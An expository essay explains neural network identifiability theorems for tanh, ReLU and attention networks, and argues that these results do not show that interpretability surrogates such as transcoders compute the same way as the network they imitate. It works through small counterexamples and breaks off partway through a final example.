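# Why functional identifiability does not extend to surrogate models of a different architecture

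## Networks, surrogates and what a matching function could show

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. For some sets of networks, mathematicians have proved that the function alone fixes those numbers, apart from a few harmless rearrangements. A network in such a set is *identifiable*, which means that anyone who knew its output for every possible input could in principle recover those numbers. Interpretability researchers, who try to find out how trained networks reach their outputs, often build a second, more readable model that imitates the network and study that instead. The uniqueness results compare only networks within one specified set, and the imitation usually lies outside it. When it does, the results don't show that the two models work alike inside, even if they have the same function.

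### Architecture, weights and function

A neuron in an artificial network multiplies each of its inputs by a number, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a fixed *activation function*. A common choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive totals and replaces negative ones by zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Two ReLU neurons already make a useful network:

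y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

When x is 3, the left-hand neuron gives 3 and the right-hand one gives 0. When x is −3, the outputs are swapped. In both cases, y is the absolute value of x. Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, treats the absolute value as just a convenient way to write this exact network.

The *architecture* is the network's layout before its numbers are chosen, here one input, a layer of two ReLU neurons and one output. The *weights* are the multipliers and added constants, which in practice a training procedure sets. The *function* is the resulting rule from inputs to outputs, here "take the absolute value". Vlačić and Bölcskei (2019), in *Neural Network Identifiability for a Family of Sigmoidal Nonlinearities*, similarly define a network as a list of layer widths followed by each layer's weights. Under their definition, the list has a function only once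 someone has also chosen the activation function.

Different weights can give the same function. Swapping the two neurons leaves y unchanged. So does doubling the input to a ReLU neuron and halving its output, since ½ · ReLU(2x) equals ReLU(x). With tanh, an S-shaped activation function, flipping the signs of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights together also leaves y unchanged. Because of these *trivial symmetries*, *Not all solutions are created equal* (2025) describes artificial networks as almost always non-identifiable in the strictest sense, and the theorems guarantee recovery of the weights only up to such changes.

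### Inside a language model

A language model predicts the next *token* (a word or piece of a word) in a text. Most current ones are transformers. For each token, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every component takes that list as input and adds its own output back to it, as Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, set out. Attention components move information from one token's position to another's. An *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its classic form it computes

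output = W₂ · ReLU(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the residual stream at that position, the rows of W₁ hold the neurons' incoming weights, and the columns of W₂ hold their outgoing weights. This is the absolute-value network on a larger scale, typically with thousands of neurons and long lists of numbers at both ends.

A researcher who has the weights can inspect these neurons, but interpreting them is difficult because many are *polysemantic*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a neuron as polysemantic if it responds strongly to at least two distinct concepts and interfering with it changes the model's behaviour on both. The usual explanation is that a model has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many of them. A reader can therefore learn rather little from a list of the active neurons.

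### Surrogates and their features

A *surrogate* is a second model fitted to imitate a network, or part of one, and studied in its place. It can be a decision tree or a short list of rules, for example. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) contrasts surrogates with pruning, which simplifies a model within its own parametric class, whereas a surrogate may belong to a different class. That freedom makes surrogates readable, but it is also why functional identifiability does not extend to them. *Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the original's. Researchers usually measure it on a finite sample of inputs, so even a perfect score does not show that the two models agree on every input.

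A common surrogate for language models is the *transcoder*, a wide layer that predicts an MLP layer's output from that layer's input while keeping nearly all of its units at zero on any given token. Each unit, called a *feature*, has a read direction, which determines how active it becomes, and a write direction, which it adds to the output in proportion to that activity. In a transcoder for the small language model GPT-2, Dunefsky and colleagues found a feature that responds most to the fragments "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski". They interpreted it as a feature for European surnames, mainly Polish ones, whereas few neurons are this easy to label.

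*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) uses a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT), whose features can write to the outputs of their own and all later MLP layers. Replacing a model's MLP layers with transcoders while keeping its attention gives a *replacement model*. An *attribution graph* shows, for one prompt, how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. For example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the graph for this prompt, paths start at "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group", run through features that promote each word's first letter, and meet at features that promote "DAG".

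This account explains the replacement model. Whether it also explains the language model depends on whether the features have *counterparts*. A counterpart is something in the original network that plays the same causal role as the feature does in the surrogate. For the surname feature, it might be a neuron, or a pattern across many neurons, that becomes active on the same names and feeds the same later steps.

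### Same outputs, same weights, same steps

Two models can be compared by their outputs, their weights or the steps they compute by, and they can match in one respect but differ in another. For example, two sorting programs can produce the same outputs by different steps. Selection sort finds the smallest item, swaps it into first place, and repeats this on the remaining items. Merge sort sorts each half of the list and then interleaves the halves. Given 4, 3, 2, 1, selection sort passes through 1, 3, 2, 4, while merge sort passes through 3, 4, 1, 2. Both finish with 1, 2, 3, 4, so someone who saw only the starting and finished lists could not tell which program had run.

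Reordering a network's neurons changes its weights and nothing else. This is a little like renaming every variable in merge sort, which changes the program's text but not its steps.

Michael Dawson's LibreTexts textbook page *Algorithms from Artifacts* explains that, in principle, infinitely many algorithms can compute any given input-output mapping. Evidence about which algorithm a system uses must therefore come from more than its answers. For example, a calculator that takes steadily longer to compute 9 × 1, 9 × 2 and 9 × 3 may be multiplying by repeated addition. Characteristic errors and, where observable, intermediate results also help.

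The same thing happens in transformers. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) hard-coded six transformers to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each of 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and check the result, and two use counting arguments that detect duplicates. From each they generated 100 variants that differ in architecture and weights but keep the method. All 600 models scored above 96 per cent, so their outputs nearly coincide, but their internal activations do not. A measure of how hard it is to tell two methods apart by those activations averaged 0.43 between sorting methods and 0.01 between sorting and counting methods. Sun and Toneva built the methods in by hand, so the steps are known to differ.

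If two networks share an architecture and have equal weights, they compute the same steps and give the same outputs. Equal outputs don't guarantee equal weights or equal steps unless a theorem proves it. Weights mostly can't be compared across architectures because the two lists of numbers don't match up, so the remaining question is whether the steps agree. A surrogate that reaches its outputs by the same intermediate steps as the original has *mechanistic faithfulness*. Ameisen and colleagues test for it by disturbing an intermediate value in both models and checking whether the later values change similarly.

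"The same steps" is an ambiguous phrase. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) reports several subnetworks that reproduce a single network's behaviour, and several algorithms that fit its internal states. A claim of faithfulness therefore needs a stated level of description. For transcoders, that level is the individual feature and its effects on other features, since those are the nodes and edges of an attribution graph.

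### The tempting inference

These ideas invite a short argument:

1. A network's function can determine its weights, and the weights fix the steps.
2. The surrogate has the network's function.
3. So the surrogate reveals the network's mechanism.

Ameisen and colleagues state outright that accurate reconstruction does not guarantee shared mechanisms, and they do not make this argument. But a reader who took a high fidelity score as sufficient evidence for an attribution graph would need something like it, so it matters exactly where the argument fails.

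It goes wrong in passing from the network to the surrogate. A *family* is the set of networks that a theorem compares, for example all layered tanh networks whose weights meet certain conditions, the case that the mathematician Charles Fefferman settled. In Vlačić and Bölcskei's definition, a family with a given activation function is identifiable when the following holds for any two networks N₁ and N₂ *in that family*:

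if N₁(x) = N₂(x) for every input x, then N₁ and N₂ are equal up to the permitted symmetries.

The theorem applies only if both networks belong to the family it covers and use the same activation function. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) describes identifiability results in similar terms, with symmetries that depend on the activation function and the architecture. If only the original belongs to the family, the theorem does not apply to the pair, however well their outputs agree.

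A transcoder usually has many more units than the layer it imitates, and its activation function may be different. The CLT features use a variant of ReLU that stays at zero until the input passes a threshold, while many current language models have gated MLP layers, which the formula above does not describe. A CLT also has different connections, because one feature can write to many layers, whereas an MLP neuron writes only to the output of its own layer.

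Choosing a larger family that contains both models would help only if the surrogate never exactly matched the network's function. In the theorems at issue, two networks are equal up to trivial symmetries only if they have the same number of layers and the same widths. If the family contained a network and a wider surrogate with exactly the same function, that pair would be a counterexample, and the family would not be identifiable.

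Changing a surrogate's architecture can change the steps in the graph it produces. Ameisen and colleagues gave one language model the analogy "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" and drew its graph with two kinds of surrogate. With a separate transcoder at each layer, the graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen features, each activating the next. With a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), that path collapsed into features at layer 1. The shorter graph is easier to read, but the two graphs give different sequences of steps for the same model and prompt, so they cannot both match the model step for step.

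The argument's other premise, that the surrogate has the network's function, is also doubtful in practice. When Ameisen and colleagues ran a full replacement model for an 18-layer transformer, its most likely next token matched the original's on about half of their test prompts. Agreement on a sample of inputs also may not extend to others. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of surrogate, openly available language models used in place of closed ones. They compared eleven models on yes-or-no reading questions, then deleted sentences from the prompts one at a time to see which deletions shifted the answer. The median squared correlation between two models was 0.72 for their leaning towards yes or no, and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions. A prompt with a sentence missing is another input, so two models with exactly the same function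 would have agreed on both measures. A surrogate that matched the network on every input would avoid this problem, but it would still be outside the family.

### What a missing guarantee leaves open

A surrogate may compute its outputs the same way as the original network, even though functional identifiability does not guarantee it. There is reason to expect some agreement. Olah points out that a transcoder has to reproduce the original's intermediate results layer by layer, which leaves much less room for divergence than matching only the final output would. Similarly, two sorting programs that had to hold the same list in memory after every operation would probably be the same program. However, a transcoder can still compute a layer's output differently from the original, and Olah constructs a case where one does.

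The lack of a guarantee also matters when a search of a surrogate finds nothing. Barez and colleagues imagine researchers who search a surrogate for circuits that produce deception and find none. The original network could still contain such circuits, since it may compute the same outputs differently.

There is direct evidence that some features have counterparts in the original network. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, examined 13 publicly available transcoders and found features whose reading and writing directions both line up with those of a single neuron in the original MLP layer. In late layers, such features account for roughly half of all feature activity. At their highest activations, the matching neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features, which casts doubt on the usual reason for using surrogates. The other features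 varied more between training runs, although many also had a clear meaning to a human reader.

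## Theorems: when a network's function determines its weights

Since the early 1990s, mathematicians have proved uniqueness theorems for neural networks. The theorems differ in which pairs of networks they compare.

### The definition

Vlačić and Bölcskei define identifiability in terms of an activation function ρ, a class 𝒩 of networks with given numbers of inputs and outputs, and an equivalence relation ~ that specifies which differences in weights to ignore. The class is identifiable if any two members with the same function are equivalent under ~. Identifiability therefore depends on the class as well as on the network. A class with only one member is always identifiable, because it contains no other network with the same function. Adding members can only make the condition harder to satisfy.

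Some networks have to stay out of the class whatever the activation function. Suppose two neurons in a layer have the same incoming weights and the same added constant. Their outputs are always equal, so only the sum of their outgoing weights affects the function:

1·tanh(x) + 2·tanh(x) = 5·tanh(x) − 2·tanh(x)

Vlačić and Bölcskei call such neurons a clone pair. If networks with the same function may differ only in the order of their neurons, the largest class that could be identifiable is the class of all networks without clones.

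Trivial symmetries, such as reordering neurons, preserve the function of every network in an architecture. A *hidden symmetry* is any other change to the weights that preserves the function of a particular network. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a single neuron, ReLU(ax + b). When a = 0, the neuron always outputs zero whether b is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns 0 into −1. A network is identifiable within its family if it has no hidden symmetries there.

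### One hidden layer

Héctor Sussmann proved in 1992 that tanh networks with one hidden layer are identifiable if they have no superfluous neurons. Two such networks with the same function differ only in the order of their neurons and in sign flips.

A condition that Albertini and Sontag, in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*, place on the activation function σ helps to explain why. Take any stretched and shifted copies of σ,

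σ(b₁x + β₁), σ(b₂x + β₂), …, σ(bₙx + βₙ),

where every b is nonzero and no two copies have the same b and β up to a joint change of sign. The condition is that these copies and the constant 1 are linearly independent: a weighted sum of them is zero for every x only if all the multipliers are zero. The tanh function satisfies this condition. ReLU does not, since ReLU(2x) − 2·ReLU(x) = 0.

If two networks with one hidden layer compute the same function, their difference is a weighted sum of copies of σ that equals zero everywhere. A neuron in the first network with no match in the second would need an outgoing weight of zero, which would make it superfluous. So every neuron has a match, with the same incoming and outgoing weights up to sign. The two networks must therefore have the same number of neurons, which was not an assumption.

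The argument needs both networks to use the same σ, because the independence condition does not cover sums that mix two activation functions. Such sums can indeed cancel. If s is the logistic function, s(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then

tanh(x) = 2·s(2x) − 1

so a tanh neuron and a logistic neuron can have exactly the same function with different weights.

Albertini and Sontag proved a similar theorem for recurrent networks, which carry a state from one step to the next. The new state is σ(Ax + Bu), where x is the old state and u the input, and the output is Cx. Both networks must use the same σ, which has to be odd and satisfy the independence condition. The rows of B must be nonzero and distinct up to sign. Both networks must also be *observable*, which means that any two different starting states lead to different outputs for some sequence of inputs. Under these conditions, two networks that behave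 the same have the same A, B, C and starting states, up to reordering and sign flips. Albertini and Sontag show that observability is also necessary, since starting states that always lead to the same outputs can't be distinguished by behaviour. Zhao and colleagues report that Albertini and Sontag's 1993 result for feedforward networks covers activation functions with σ(0) = 0, σ′(0) ≠ 0 and σ″(0) = 0, but it also requires both networks to use the same σ.

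### Deep tanh networks

Simple subtraction no longer works with several layers, because a deeper neuron's output is not just a stretched and shifted copy of σ. Fefferman and Markel, in *Recovering a Feed-Forward Net From Its Output*, sketched a different proof in 1993 for layered networks with the activation function tanh(z/2). Their theorem covers networks that satisfy these conditions:

- Every added constant is nonzero, and no two constants in a layer have the same absolute value.
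- Every weight is nonzero.
- If two neurons in a layer of width D receive input from the same neuron below, the ratio of the two weights is not a fraction p/q with q between 1 and 100D².

If two such networks compute the same function, they have the same depth, widths and weights, up to reordering and sign flips.

The conditions exclude almost no weights, in the sense that weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution satisfy them with probability one. But Vlačić and Bölcskei point out that the conditions require every neuron to connect to every neuron in the next layer, which isn't true of many practical networks.

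The proof recovers the network in steps:

1. **One input and one output.** Set all inputs except one to zero and look at a single output. This leaves a function of one number, t.

2. **Complex inputs.** For real z, tanh(z/2) is smooth and stays between −1 and 1. For complex z, it becomes infinite at ±πi, ±3πi, ±5πi and so on. These points are its *poles*. The output has only one smooth extension to complex t, so its poles depend on the function alone and not on which weights produced it.

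3. **The first layer's poles.** A first-layer neuron tanh((wt + θ)/2) has poles at t = ((2m + 1)πi − θ)/w for every whole number m. They form a vertical column in the complex plane with a spacing of 2π/|w|. For w = 2 and θ = 1, the column crosses the real axis at −½ and the poles are π apart. Taking w = −2 and θ = −1 gives the same column, which is the sign-flip symmetry.

4. **The deeper layers' poles.** Near a pole t₀ of a first-layer neuron, the total input to a second-layer neuron grows without limit, roughly as A/(t − t₀) for some constant A. It therefore equals infinitely many of the values ±πi, ±3πi, … as t approaches t₀. So the second-layer neuron has infinitely many poles crowded around t₀. The third layer's poles crowd around the second layer's in the same way.

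5. **Depth.** Start with all the points where the output is singular. Keep only the points around which others crowd, and repeat. The number of rounds until nothing remains is the number of layers.

6. **The first layer's width and weights.** The last set before nothing remains consists of the first layer's columns. The number of columns is the layer's width, and their spacings and positions give its weights and constants up to sign.

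7. **The later layers.** Magnify the neighbourhood of a known pole t₀ by plotting A/(t − t₀) instead of t. The next layer's crowded poles then become almost evenly spaced, with one series for each neuron. Their number gives the width and their spacing gives the weights, and the same procedure works for the layer after that.

Steps 6 and 7 rely on the condition about fractions. If one neuron's poles were at the odd whole numbers and another's at the even ones, together they would look like a single neuron with poles at all the whole numbers. Poles from different neurons can also cancel, and Fefferman's full proof deals with that case separately.

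Fefferman and Markel's theorem shows identifiability only within a family of networks, even though it does not assume the number of layers or neurons. They imagine an unknown network in a black box and conclude that its outputs for arbitrary inputs contain enough information, in principle, to determine the number of layers and the number of neurons in each. But the theorem assumes that the box contains a layered tanh network satisfying the conditions, so the result covers only those networks.

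Prime factorisation is similar. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way, apart from their order. The number 12 therefore determines both how many prime factors it has and what they are: 2, 2 and 3. But 12 is also 3 × 4 and 5 + 7, and unique factorisation doesn't rule these out because it applies only to products of primes.

In the same way, Fefferman and Markel's theorem rules out a second tanh network with different widths computing the same function, but not a network with attention, skip connections or a different activation function. If the black box contained such a network, and it computed exactly the same function as one of their tanh networks, their procedure would return the tanh network instead.

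To weaken the conditions, Vlačić and Bölcskei considered a broad range of activation functions, which includes tanh and the logistic function but not ReLU. For each one, they constructed an arbitrarily close activation function that makes all networks without clones identifiable, whatever their depths and widths. This result does not extend to the original activation function. The clipped ReLU, which is ReLU with a ceiling at 1, can also be approximated in this way, but clone-free networks that use the clipped ReLU itself are not identifiable.

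### Reading weights from the creases of a ReLU network

The proof with poles does not apply to ReLU networks, whose functions consist of flat pieces that meet at creases. Each crease occurs where a neuron switches on or off. David Rolnick and Konrad Kording showed in 2020 how to use the creases to recover the weights.

Suppose a network has inputs x₁ and x₂ and first-layer neurons a = ReLU(x₁) and b = ReLU(x₂). Neuron a switches on at the vertical line x₁ = 0, and neuron b at the horizontal line x₂ = 0. The line where a first-layer neuron switches on, called its crease, is always straight, and its direction and position determine the neuron's incoming weights and constant up to scaling.

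Now add a second-layer neuron c = ReLU(2a + b − 1), which switches on where 2a + b = 1. Where that is depends on which first-layer neurons are on:

- Where x₁ is negative, a is zero and the crease is the horizontal line x₂ = 1.
- Where both inputs are positive, it is the line 2x₁ + x₂ = 1, which falls from (0, 1) to (½, 0).
- Where x₂ is negative, b is zero and the crease is the vertical line x₁ = ½.

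So the crease of c bends exactly where it crosses the creases of a and b. The bends show that c comes after a and b, and the slope of −2 between them shows that c's weight on a is twice its weight on b. If the weight on a were 3, the slope would be −3.

The method needs the creases to be visible in the final output, since a later layer that is entirely off can hide them. It also needs the creases of neurons in neighbouring layers to cross. Grillo and Montúfar (2026) restate the result with these conditions explicit in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*. If two networks of the same architecture satisfy the conditions and compute the same function, all their hidden layers except the last agree up to reordering and rescaling of neurons. In the last hidden layer, the function may not determine on which side of its crease a neuron is active, because ReLU(z) and ReLU(−z) have the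 same crease and differ only by z, which has no crease, and other neurons can sometimes compensate for that difference.

Grillo and Montúfar also distinguish three strengths of uniqueness within a single architecture. A theorem may compare a network with every other network of its architecture, with all *generic* ones (those that avoid certain exceptional coincidences among their weights), or only with those that satisfy special geometric conditions. Rolnick and Kording's theorem is of the last and weakest kind. It doesn't rule out that a network satisfying their conditions has the same function as one that doesn't. In *Functional vs. parametric equivalence of ReLU networks*, Phuong and Lampert considered architectures whose layers never get wider and constructed networks whose function determines the weights up to reordering and scaling. Grillo and Montúfar read this result as holding among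 generic networks.

### Most ReLU architectures, but not all of their networks

Grillo and Montúfar's own theorem, which is of the strongest kind, covers every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and at least two neurons in each hidden layer. Each of these architectures has some networks that are identifiable among all networks of that architecture, and that remain identifiable after any sufficiently small change to their weights.

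The number of independent ways to vary the function is therefore the number of weights and constants minus the number of hidden neurons, because each hidden neuron's weights can be rescaled in one way without changing the function. For example, a network with two inputs, three hidden neurons and one output has 13 weights and constants, so its function can vary in 10 independent ways.

The word "most" in the paper's title refers to architectures. Grillo and Montúfar leave open what share of an architecture's possible weights is identifiable. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) shows that, in the architectures it covers, with two hidden layers of widths n₁ and n₂, the non-identifiable share is at most n₂·2^(−n₁) + n₁·2^(−n₁n₂). With ten neurons in each hidden layer, this bound is just under 1 per cent.

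Grillo and Montúfar call a network *minimal* if no network with fewer neurons in some layer, and no more in any other, has the same function. They show that some minimal networks are still not identifiable, so having spare neurons is not the only reason the remaining networks are non-identifiable.

Their construction uses neurons that never switch off. Suppose that the last hidden layer receives two numbers, h₁ and h₂, which are never negative because they come from ReLU neurons. Two of its neurons are

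p = ReLU(h₁ + 2h₂ + 1) and q = ReLU(2h₁ + h₂ + 1)

Both totals are always positive, so ReLU has no effect on them. We can therefore replace p by a new neuron

r = ReLU(2h₁ + 2.5h₂ + 1.5)

which always equals p + ½q. Wherever the output used p, it can use r − ½q instead. The function stays exactly the same, but no reordering or rescaling turns p into r.

Counting dimensions shows that such networks can be minimal. There are four independent ways to mix two always-on neurons. Two are ordinary rescalings and the other two are hidden symmetries, so the functions of these networks form a set with two dimensions fewer than the architecture allows. Removing any neuron would lose at least three dimensions, so most of these functions need every neuron. The proof covers architectures with at least two hidden layers, at least two neurons in every layer including the output, and at least four in the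 last hidden layer.

This is a bigger problem for interpretation than a free choice of scale. Doubling a neuron's scale doesn't change what it responds to, but p and r respond to different combinations of h₁ and h₂, and the function gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Grillo and Montúfar also give an example in which the order of the computation is ambiguous. These two networks have the same architecture and the same function:

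| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| First layer | a = ReLU(x₁), b = ReLU(x₂) | a = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), b = ReLU(x₁ − x₂ − 1) |
| Second layer | u = ReLU(a − b − 1), v = ReLU(a − 2b − 1) | u = ReLU((a − b − 1)/2), v = ReLU((a − 3b − 1)/2) |
| Output | v − u | v − u |
| Values of a, b, u, v for x₁ = 5, x₂ = 1 | 5, 1, 3, 2 | 6, 3, 1, 0 |
| Output for that input | −1 | −1 |

The function's crease along x₂ = 0 comes from the first-layer neuron b in network A and from the second-layer neuron u in network B. This can happen only with exceptional weights, which the definition of generic networks excludes. Grillo and Montúfar show that in a generic network, wherever one neuron's crease bends at another's, the creases determine which of the two neurons is in the earlier layer.

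### Attention, normalisation and gated layers

Current language models contain components that none of these theorems cover. The best understood is attention. An attention layer consists of several *heads*, each of which scores pairs of tokens to decide how much information to move between them. For tokens with number lists x and y, the score is

x · W_Q · W_Kᵀ · yᵀ

where W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. The head's function depends only on their product. If we multiply W_Q by an invertible matrix and W_K by a matrix that cancels it, nothing changes. The two matrices that determine what information the head moves, W_V and W_O, have the same freedom.

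*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) restates a 2025 theorem that a single attention layer has only two kinds of symmetry: reordering its heads, and changing the matrices within a head in ways that leave their products the same. The theorem assumes that the matrices have full rank and that no two heads have the same product W_Q·W_Kᵀ. Under these assumptions, two attention layers with the same function have the same number of heads. The function determines the products but leaves the individual matrices largely free. For example, W_Q can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if W_K is changed to cancel it. In a head of dimension 64, this matrix alone has 64² = 4,096 free entries.

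Many models reduce this freedom with *rotary position encoding*, which inserts a rotation between W_Q and W_Kᵀ that depends on the distance between the two tokens. The cancelling matrix must then be compatible with all these rotations. Tran and colleagues show that this leaves only 64 free numbers in the example. In *grouped-query attention*, several heads also share the same keys, the vectors that W_K produces. *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026) calculates that the two techniques together reduce the number of undetermined parameters from H·D² to G·D, for H heads of dimension D in G groups. With 32 heads of dimension 128 in 8 groups, the number falls from 524,288 to 1,024.

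Other components have symmetries too. Zhao and colleagues note that doubling the weights just before a normalisation step often has no effect, because the step rescales its inputs to a standard size. They also describe a symmetry of the softmax, which turns a model's final scores into probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged.

In a gated MLP layer, each unit computes two numbers from the same input, passes one through an activation function, and multiplies the result by the other. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that we can multiply the weights for that other number by a constant and divide the unit's outgoing weights by the same constant without changing the network's function. To prove an identifiability theorem, we must also show that the symmetries we have found are the only changes to the weights that preserve the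 function.

Theorems about separate components also do not automatically combine into one about the whole network. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* proves that in some ReLU networks, the first two layers are identifiable as a pair, and so are the second and third, but all three together are not. The first two layers of these networks produce only a limited range of values, and the third layer's neurons never switch off within that range, so those neurons can mix in the same way as p and q.

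*Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves a theorem about networks with many attention layers in sequence. The networks have one head per layer and no MLP layers, skip connections or masks (which stop tokens from using later tokens). For almost all weights, the network's function determines the combined effect of all the W_V matrices and each layer's attention scores as a function of the original input.

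The proof uses inputs whose tokens differ only by a small amount ε. The first layer shifts the average token by an amount proportional to ε² and passes on differences of only about ε³. The second layer's shift is then proportional to ε⁶ and the third's to ε¹⁸, so the proof can separate the layers by the size of their effects. But sometimes a layer makes all the tokens exactly equal, and then no later layer affects the function. Konda gives a three-layer example with two tokens in which one cannot tell from the function whether the third layer's score matrix is zero.

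*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* proves a weaker result, about activations rather than weights. Under certain assumptions, if two models have the same behaviour, an invertible affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift) converts the final-layer activations of one into those of the other. The basic reason is that if both models compute their output scores linearly from the final layer without losing information, each final layer can be calculated from the scores. The result covers only the last layer, and it does not match individual features, because an affine map can turn one coordinate into a mixture of many.

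### Limited queries and inexact outputs

Most of these theorems also assume that two functions agree exactly on every input. The inputs are lists of real numbers, which can be changed by arbitrarily small amounts. Someone who can only send text to a language model must choose from a limited set of tokens, so they cannot move an input gradually towards a crease. A researcher with access to the weights can feed any numbers into a single layer, but only finitely many times. Zhao and colleagues mention a result for ReLU networks in which agreement on part of the input space is enough, under suitable conditions. Grillo and Montúfar list identifiability from finite data as an open question.

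Small errors are an even bigger problem, because two networks can agree to several decimal places even when the theorem implies that their architectures differ. For example, adding a neuron with an outgoing weight of one millionth to a tanh network barely changes the outputs, but it gives the network a different width and an additional series of poles.

Konda measured the effect of noise in an attention network where everything was known except one number in the last layer. The exact function determines that number. With random errors of about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ in the output, the typical error in the recovered value was 0.5 per cent, and with errors of about 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ it was 131 per cent. The surrogates that researchers use for language models are much less accurate than this. For example, the full replacement model that Ameisen and colleagues tested often gave a different most likely next token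 from the original model.

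## Counterexamples: different architectures with the same function

A surrogate with no errors could still reach its outputs by different steps from the original. Networks with one or two units are enough to show this and small enough to check by hand.

### The absolute value

Apart from trivial symmetries, ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) is the only network with one input, two ReLU units and one output that computes the absolute value of x. Every network of that kind has the form

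y = c₁·ReLU(w₁x + b₁) + c₂·ReLU(w₂x + b₂) + d

and the graph of the absolute value determines the weights:

1. The graph has a single kink, at x = 0. A unit with nonzero w and c makes a kink at x = −b/w, so two such units must have their kinks in the same place.
2. The graph slopes on both sides of the kink. One unit alone would leave it flat on the side where the unit is off. So both units must have nonzero weights, and they must be active on opposite sides of zero, which makes b₁ and b₂ zero.
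3. Let w₁ be the positive weight and w₂ the negative one. The slope of 1 on the right requires c₁w₁ = 1, and the slope of −1 on the left requires c₂w₂ = −1. The graph passes through the origin, so d = 0.

Only the order of the units and each unit's scale remain free. Setting w₁ = 1 and w₂ = −1 gives ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x).

Now add a *skip path*, a connection that takes the input to the output without passing through any unit, much as the residual stream carries information past each MLP layer. One unit is then enough, and there are two ways to use it:

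|x| = x + 2·ReLU(−x)

|x| = −x + 2·ReLU(x)

Both follow from a general rule. The larger of two numbers u and v is u plus any amount by which v exceeds u, so max(u, v) = u + ReLU(v − u). The absolute value is the larger of x and −x, and we can take either one as u.

The outputs of the three networks agree at every x, but the units behave differently:

| | ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) | x + 2·ReLU(−x) | −x + 2·ReLU(x) |
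|---|---|---|---|
| Active unit at x = 3 | ReLU(x) | none | ReLU(x) |
| Contributions at x = 3 | unit 3 | skip path 3 | unit 6, skip path −3 |
| Output at x = 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Active unit at x = −3 | ReLU(−x) | ReLU(−x) | none |
| Contributions at x = −3 | unit 3 | unit 6, skip path −3 | skip path 3 |
| Output at x = −3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Suppose someone wants to explain the output at x = 3. In the network without a skip path, a unit that responds to positive numbers produces it. In x + 2·ReLU(−x), no unit is active and the skip path passes the input through unchanged. In −x + 2·ReLU(x), a unit contributes 6 and the skip path subtracts 3. Each explanation is correct only for its own network.

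Deleting a unit also affects the networks differently. Removing ReLU(−x) changes the output at x = −3 from 3 to 0 in the network without a skip path, but from 3 to −3 in x + 2·ReLU(−x). Choosing inputs and reading outputs cannot reveal this difference. Measuring how the output responds to small changes in the input cannot reveal it either, because equal functions have equal slopes.

We could try to restore uniqueness by putting all three networks into one larger family, with two units and a skip path. But that family contains infinitely many networks for the absolute value, one for each number s:

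|x| = s·x + (1 − s)·ReLU(x) + (1 + s)·ReLU(−x)

Setting s to 0, 1 and −1 gives the three networks in the table. With s = 100, the skip path contributes 300 at x = 3, and a unit cancels 297 of it. No reordering or rescaling turns one of these networks into another. So the same function determines the weights in the family without a skip path but leaves them largely free in the family with one.

A network without a skip path can reproduce the effect of one with two extra units, since x = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x). *On minimal representations of shallow ReLU networks* (2021) uses this identity to build a network with n + 2 units for a function with n creases. The n units produce the creases, and the other two supply the remaining straight part. For the absolute value, one of the two extra units merges with the existing unit, so the total is two rather than three.

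### One unit or two

Networks can also share a function when neither has a skip path and both use the same activation function. The clipped ReLU, written ρ here, satisfies

ρ(x) = ½·ρ(2x) + ½·ρ(2x − 1)

The unit ρ(2x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and ρ(2x − 1) does the same as x goes from ½ to 1. At x = ¾, the left-hand network has one unit with the value ¾. The right-hand network has one unit at its maximum of 1 and another at ½, and half of each adds up to ¾. One graded unit in the left-hand network therefore corresponds to two units in the right-hand network, each covering half of the range.

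Vlačić and Bölcskei use this identity to build a more extreme example. They take an arbitrary clone-free network with one output x and add units that compute ρ(x) − ½·ρ(2x) − ½·ρ(2x − 1), which is always zero. The enlarged network has no clones, and it outputs zero whatever the original network computes. Networks of many different depths and widths therefore share the zero function, and the computation before the last few units cannot be recovered from that function.

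Suppose we replace ρ with σ, one of the nearby activation functions that Vlačić and Bölcskei constructed to make clone-free networks identifiable, and that σ never differs from ρ by more than a billionth. By their theorem, σ(x) and ½·σ(2x) + ½·σ(2x − 1) are different functions. But both stay within a billionth of ρ(x), so they differ by at most two billionths. Whether the family is identifiable thus depends on details of the activation function that no ordinary comparison of outputs would reveal. This is why Vlačić and Bölcskei call their theorem "not continuous" in the approximation error.

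### One layer or two

ReLU networks of different depths can also have the same function. Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*, give this pair:

ReLU(1 − ReLU(1 − x)) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

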